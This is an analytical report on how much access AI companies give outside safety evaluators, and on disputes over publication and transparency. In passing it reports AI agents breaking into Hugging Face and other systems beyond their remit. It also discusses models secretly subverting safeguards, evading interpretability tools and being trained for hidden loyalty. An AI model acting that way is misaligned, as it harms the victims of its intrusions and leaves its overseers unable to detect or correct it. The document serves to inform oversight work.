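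Fear would probably harm formal reviews least, because a contract specifies who may talk to whom. It is a greater threat to informal contact, such as when an employee brought Greenblatt's draft into the company by posting a link. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would help, but employees who have seen a colleague dismissed without a written reason may not rely on them.

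Redwood's proposal would also be weakened. Redwood suggests that outsiders could verify a company's depth figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims, but this works only if the employees are willing to talk.

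## Arrangements that limit what outsiders see

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak lost their jobs after informal contact with outsiders, and still disagree with OpenAI about what they were allowed to share. A formal agreement can settle that in advance. It can also exclude the secrets that would do the most harm if leaked, so a project gets some of the benefit of consultation at less risk. How much of the benefit remains depends on whether outsiders can do useful work without those secrets.

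### Access to the model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They had tests of dangerous capabilities in mind, but the division also applies to other arrangements.

Outsiders with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its output, which sometimes includes its reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets them retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them view and alter the model's whole internal state.

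Outsiders with deeper access to a model can find more faults, but they can also learn more of the company's secrets. For example, someone who can read the model's exact output probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. A company can limit the damage by running outsiders' tools on its own servers so that the weights never leave, closing accounts after a set period, and logging every file that outsiders open. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risk, mostly because other industries already rely on them. Some newer tools are less ready. Secure enclaves, for example, which are sealed computing environments for sensitive data, still need all parties to be online at once.

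Outside evaluators often have too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have, because they lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. They are even less likely to understand a training method well enough to improve it.

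Charnock and colleagues would have companies disclose information about training data, the settings in which people will use the model, internal test results and safeguards. Even their most generous level of disclosure does not list the model's architecture or training algorithm. Someone looking for a safer design probably needs both, though an evaluator testing whether a model can help somebody make a weapon may not need either. White-box access would let an expert infer much of the architecture, but not which alternatives the company tried or why it rejected them.

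### METR's terms at OpenAI after the July attack

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model through the company's servers. METR's staff could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

OpenAI gave outsiders more access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months, and that OpenAI set the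 terms of the inquiry and limited it to that one week.

Reuters reports that OpenAI and the researchers first planned on two days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Three people worked for six days, a total of 18 person-days, which is about a fifth of the time DeepMind's reviewers spent on a single published document. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's.

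A company can affect what outsiders publish without using a veto. The researchers changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, which also redacted confidential information. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that their wish not to deter other developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

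According to The Decoder, METR had called in late July for outside investigators to be able to go beyond transcripts by running the models involved in such incidents and analysing their training data. Transcripts show what the agents did, but training data might show why they were inclined to do it, which is closer to what an engineer would need to change.

### Six desks at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff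 to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators keeping permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The tiers let Anthropic test an evaluator's discretion with a little confidential information before sharing more, but they also give a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable during its trial.

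Accounts of the METR agreement differ on how it treats model architecture. Reuters reports that architecture is "off limits", along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, instead lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, its staff could still tell Anthropic's engineers that a different one would be safer, but without access they would have to guess.

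### OpenAI's four agreements and Altman's pledge

In September, after Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and partly trained models.

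Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a different job, according to the announcements quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will analyse models while OpenAI is training them.

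| Arrangement (2026) | What the outsiders see | Time | Who may publish | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model's answers and reasoning; replies to a questionnaire | A period before release | METR, if OpenAI approves the text | The model's internal workings |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | Transcripts of the agents' activity | Six days | The researchers, after redactions | Most events outside one week |
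| METR at Anthropic (October) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Continuing | METR, without approval but with narrow redactions | Customer data, legal advice, some or all details of architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (October) | Material for one chapter of a risk report | One review | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves | Material beyond that task |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | Apollo, after redactions | Whatever OpenAI holds back for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
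| METR at OpenAI (November) | Partly trained models, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | First of two planned assessments | METR, after redactions | Other training runs |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November) | Selected models, alignment tests and results; approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Transluce, except for results about internal-only models | Models and staff OpenAI has not approved |
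| Goodfire at OpenAI (November) | The inside of models during training | Continuing | Goodfire, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Not spelled out |

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's agreement requires its team to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on an approved list. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly.

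OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims.

The complaint is fair if "employee-like" is read literally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. But six people for four months is about 500 person-days, nearly thirty times what the Hugging Face investigators had.

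### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

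Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw goes further and can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

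The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which an evaluator who works for several companies accidentally passes on know-how.

That second rule would have a drawback. The LessWrong commenter of 2011 imagined three secret teams, each with an insight that the others needed. Someone who had worked inside two of them could notice that one had solved a problem the other was stuck on. A confidentiality agreement would normally stop that person from explaining the solution, but they might still suggest that the two teams talk.

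The right to publish matters less for finding better designs than the argument over it suggests, because an outsider can recommend a different training method in a private meeting. Publication is mainly relevant to premise 4, that the project will act on good proposals, because it puts pressure on a company that ignores them. It also lets other researchers improve the proposals.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

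### Could these outsiders propose a safer design?

None of the eight arrangements in the table involves asking outsiders to propose a different kind of AI system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. These assessors start from a design the company has already chosen.

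Some of these outside reviews could still change the next design. Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards. If Apollo finds a reward that did, the obvious remedy is to change or remove it. METR's study of the reinforcement learning run could lead to similar advice. Transluce may contribute just as much by finding gaps in OpenAI's tests, since Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers showed how badly a training method can turn out when developers rely on too few tests.

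Outsiders are much less likely to give advice about architecture, such as Greenblatt's proposal to avoid designs that let a model reason for longer without writing its reasoning down. An assessor who never learned whether a model looped could measure how hard its reasoning was to follow, but could not say whether looping was the cause. Even if outsiders had a figure for opaque serial depth, the measure Redwood proposed, they could not work out from it how to build an efficient model with less hidden reasoning.

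Limits on questions can be as damaging as limits on documents. A METR employee who spent months preparing a report on risks at several AI companies writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious link to misalignment. It could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

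METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models could think in "neuralese", and all four answered that they did not use such architectures. That was useful to know, but the question was narrow. A company planning a looped model, which raises a similar concern, could honestly give the same answer.

Confidentiality also kept METR's own people from helping one another. For months only a small group could see and discuss all the answers. When the companies cleared material for release, conversations with other researchers immediately raised new considerations. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems earlier in the year hid his progress even from his manager. Such rules reduce leaks, but they also keep people from combining their knowledge, which Hong and Page's model of problem solvers depends on.

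Withholding the architecture from groups this small may add very little safety. By the earlier estimate, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of six readers will leak it. Even if a leak made a safe design impossible, showing the architecture to all six would lower a project's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. On safety grounds, the project should show them the architecture if their advice is likely to raise its chance of success by more than that.

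The company's commercial loss from the same leak could be far larger, which may explain the secrecy better than safety does. A determined thief could also raise the risk well above 3 per cent. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outsiders can avoid much of this danger, and still see more, by using company laptops on company premises, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

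### Goodfire as a possible exception

Of the four assessors, Goodfire comes closest to giving OpenAI design input. It plans to monitor training runs, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. If it finds that a particular stage of training makes a model deceptive, those researchers will hear first and can change that stage. The other three assessors mostly produce reports, which OpenAI staff then have to turn into engineering work.

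Goodfire's independence is harder to see. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. If it had accepted, the same researchers might have done similar work as insiders. The British scientists at Los Alamos similarly blurred the line between outsiders and insiders, since they contributed most after moving there.

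Goodfire will also be improving OpenAI's existing design. Its tools could reveal that a model is hiding something without helping researchers find a kind of model that would have less opportunity to hide things. If OpenAI repeatedly adjusted its training until Goodfire's tools stopped reporting a fault, it might also select for models whose faults the tools cannot detect. Keeping some tests out of the training process would help reveal whether this had happened.

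### Publishing nearly everything

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project asked how much AI research anyone should keep secret at all, rather than how much a company could safely show a few assessors. It described four regimes and roughly estimated how much progress in algorithms would leak under each.

| Regime | Who sees the research | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from model weights, much of the training data and a few other details | 67% |
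| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors on the site; others get partly redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who stay on the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | 14% |
| A halt | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | No new algorithms to leak |

Total research transparency would give outsiders more access than any arrangement in the earlier table. Anybody could read the code and buy computing time in the same data centres as the companies' researchers. Outsiders could experiment on partly trained models and watch training runs in progress. Kokotajlo's earlier plan would have let ten thousand researchers study finished models, while total transparency would let outsiders design a different model, test it at the frontier and show everyone the results.

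To protect the weights, the plan limits all information leaving a research site to about a megabyte a second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. The limit alone would not be enough, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each could be sent out in less than 12 days. But a thief would need to use all of that capacity and disguise the weights as research material that anyone could inspect.

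Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site, and only approved reports, finished models and the people themselves come out. Outside critics would have to rely on the reports for information about a design. Algorithmic security withholds that information too, so the auditors inside would have to judge the safety argument for everyone else.

The estimates suggest that people are the main way information leaks. Filtered transparency, which lets staff and auditors go home and releases reports, raises the estimated loss from 14 per cent under algorithmic security to 47 per cent. Total transparency, which publishes almost everything, adds only another 20 points, partly because so much would already have leaked through what researchers remember. If each figure is the chance that a given method leaks, and a rival would need 12 months to rediscover it, the rival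 saves an average of about 1.7 months under algorithmic security, 5.6 under filtered transparency and 8 under total transparency.

The AI Futures Project admits that these figures are guesses. Its members are not security experts, and they would like security experts to make their own forecasts, including how quickly leaks would happen. The percentages don't account for that speed, although a secret that leaks after a year does much less harm than one that anyone can read the same afternoon.

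The AI Futures Project still prefers total transparency, despite the risk of "safety theatre", mainly because it would help governments and companies make better decisions. Its second reason is that openness makes power harder to abuse, for instance by training a model to be secretly loyal to its makers. Transparency would also let more researchers work on alignment with the latest models. The case for it therefore depends more on oversight than on the hope that an outsider will find a better design.

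### The agreement with China

This is part of a proposed deal for the United States and China to jointly regulate frontier AI. The two governments would inspect each other's data centres and limit how fast anyone improved algorithms. That limit is the plan's main protection against leaks, because it would leave fewer new secrets for a hidden project to collect. A hidden project could still use the published methods, so the AI Futures Project compares the danger of covert projects with that of poor regulation, and judges poor regulation to be worse.

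Without a deal, outsiders could still use published research to look for safer designs, but competitors could use it to build stronger models as fast as they liked. A company that published alone would also give up its lead. The argument for total transparency is therefore much weaker for a single project today than for an industry under joint control.

An arrangement between secrecy and publication might be easier to start. The AI Futures Project suggests showing research to academics and rival companies without making it public. Engineers at rival companies know how to build frontier models and have an interest in pointing out a competitor's recklessness. But they may be less willing to propose rules that would restrain their own employer, and they are the people from whom companies most want to keep their methods.

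The METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence finds total transparency attractive but calls it "a very tall order", because it would force AI companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The writer expects evaluators will have to devise a more limited system, and hopes to make a lot of progress with more embedded assessments.
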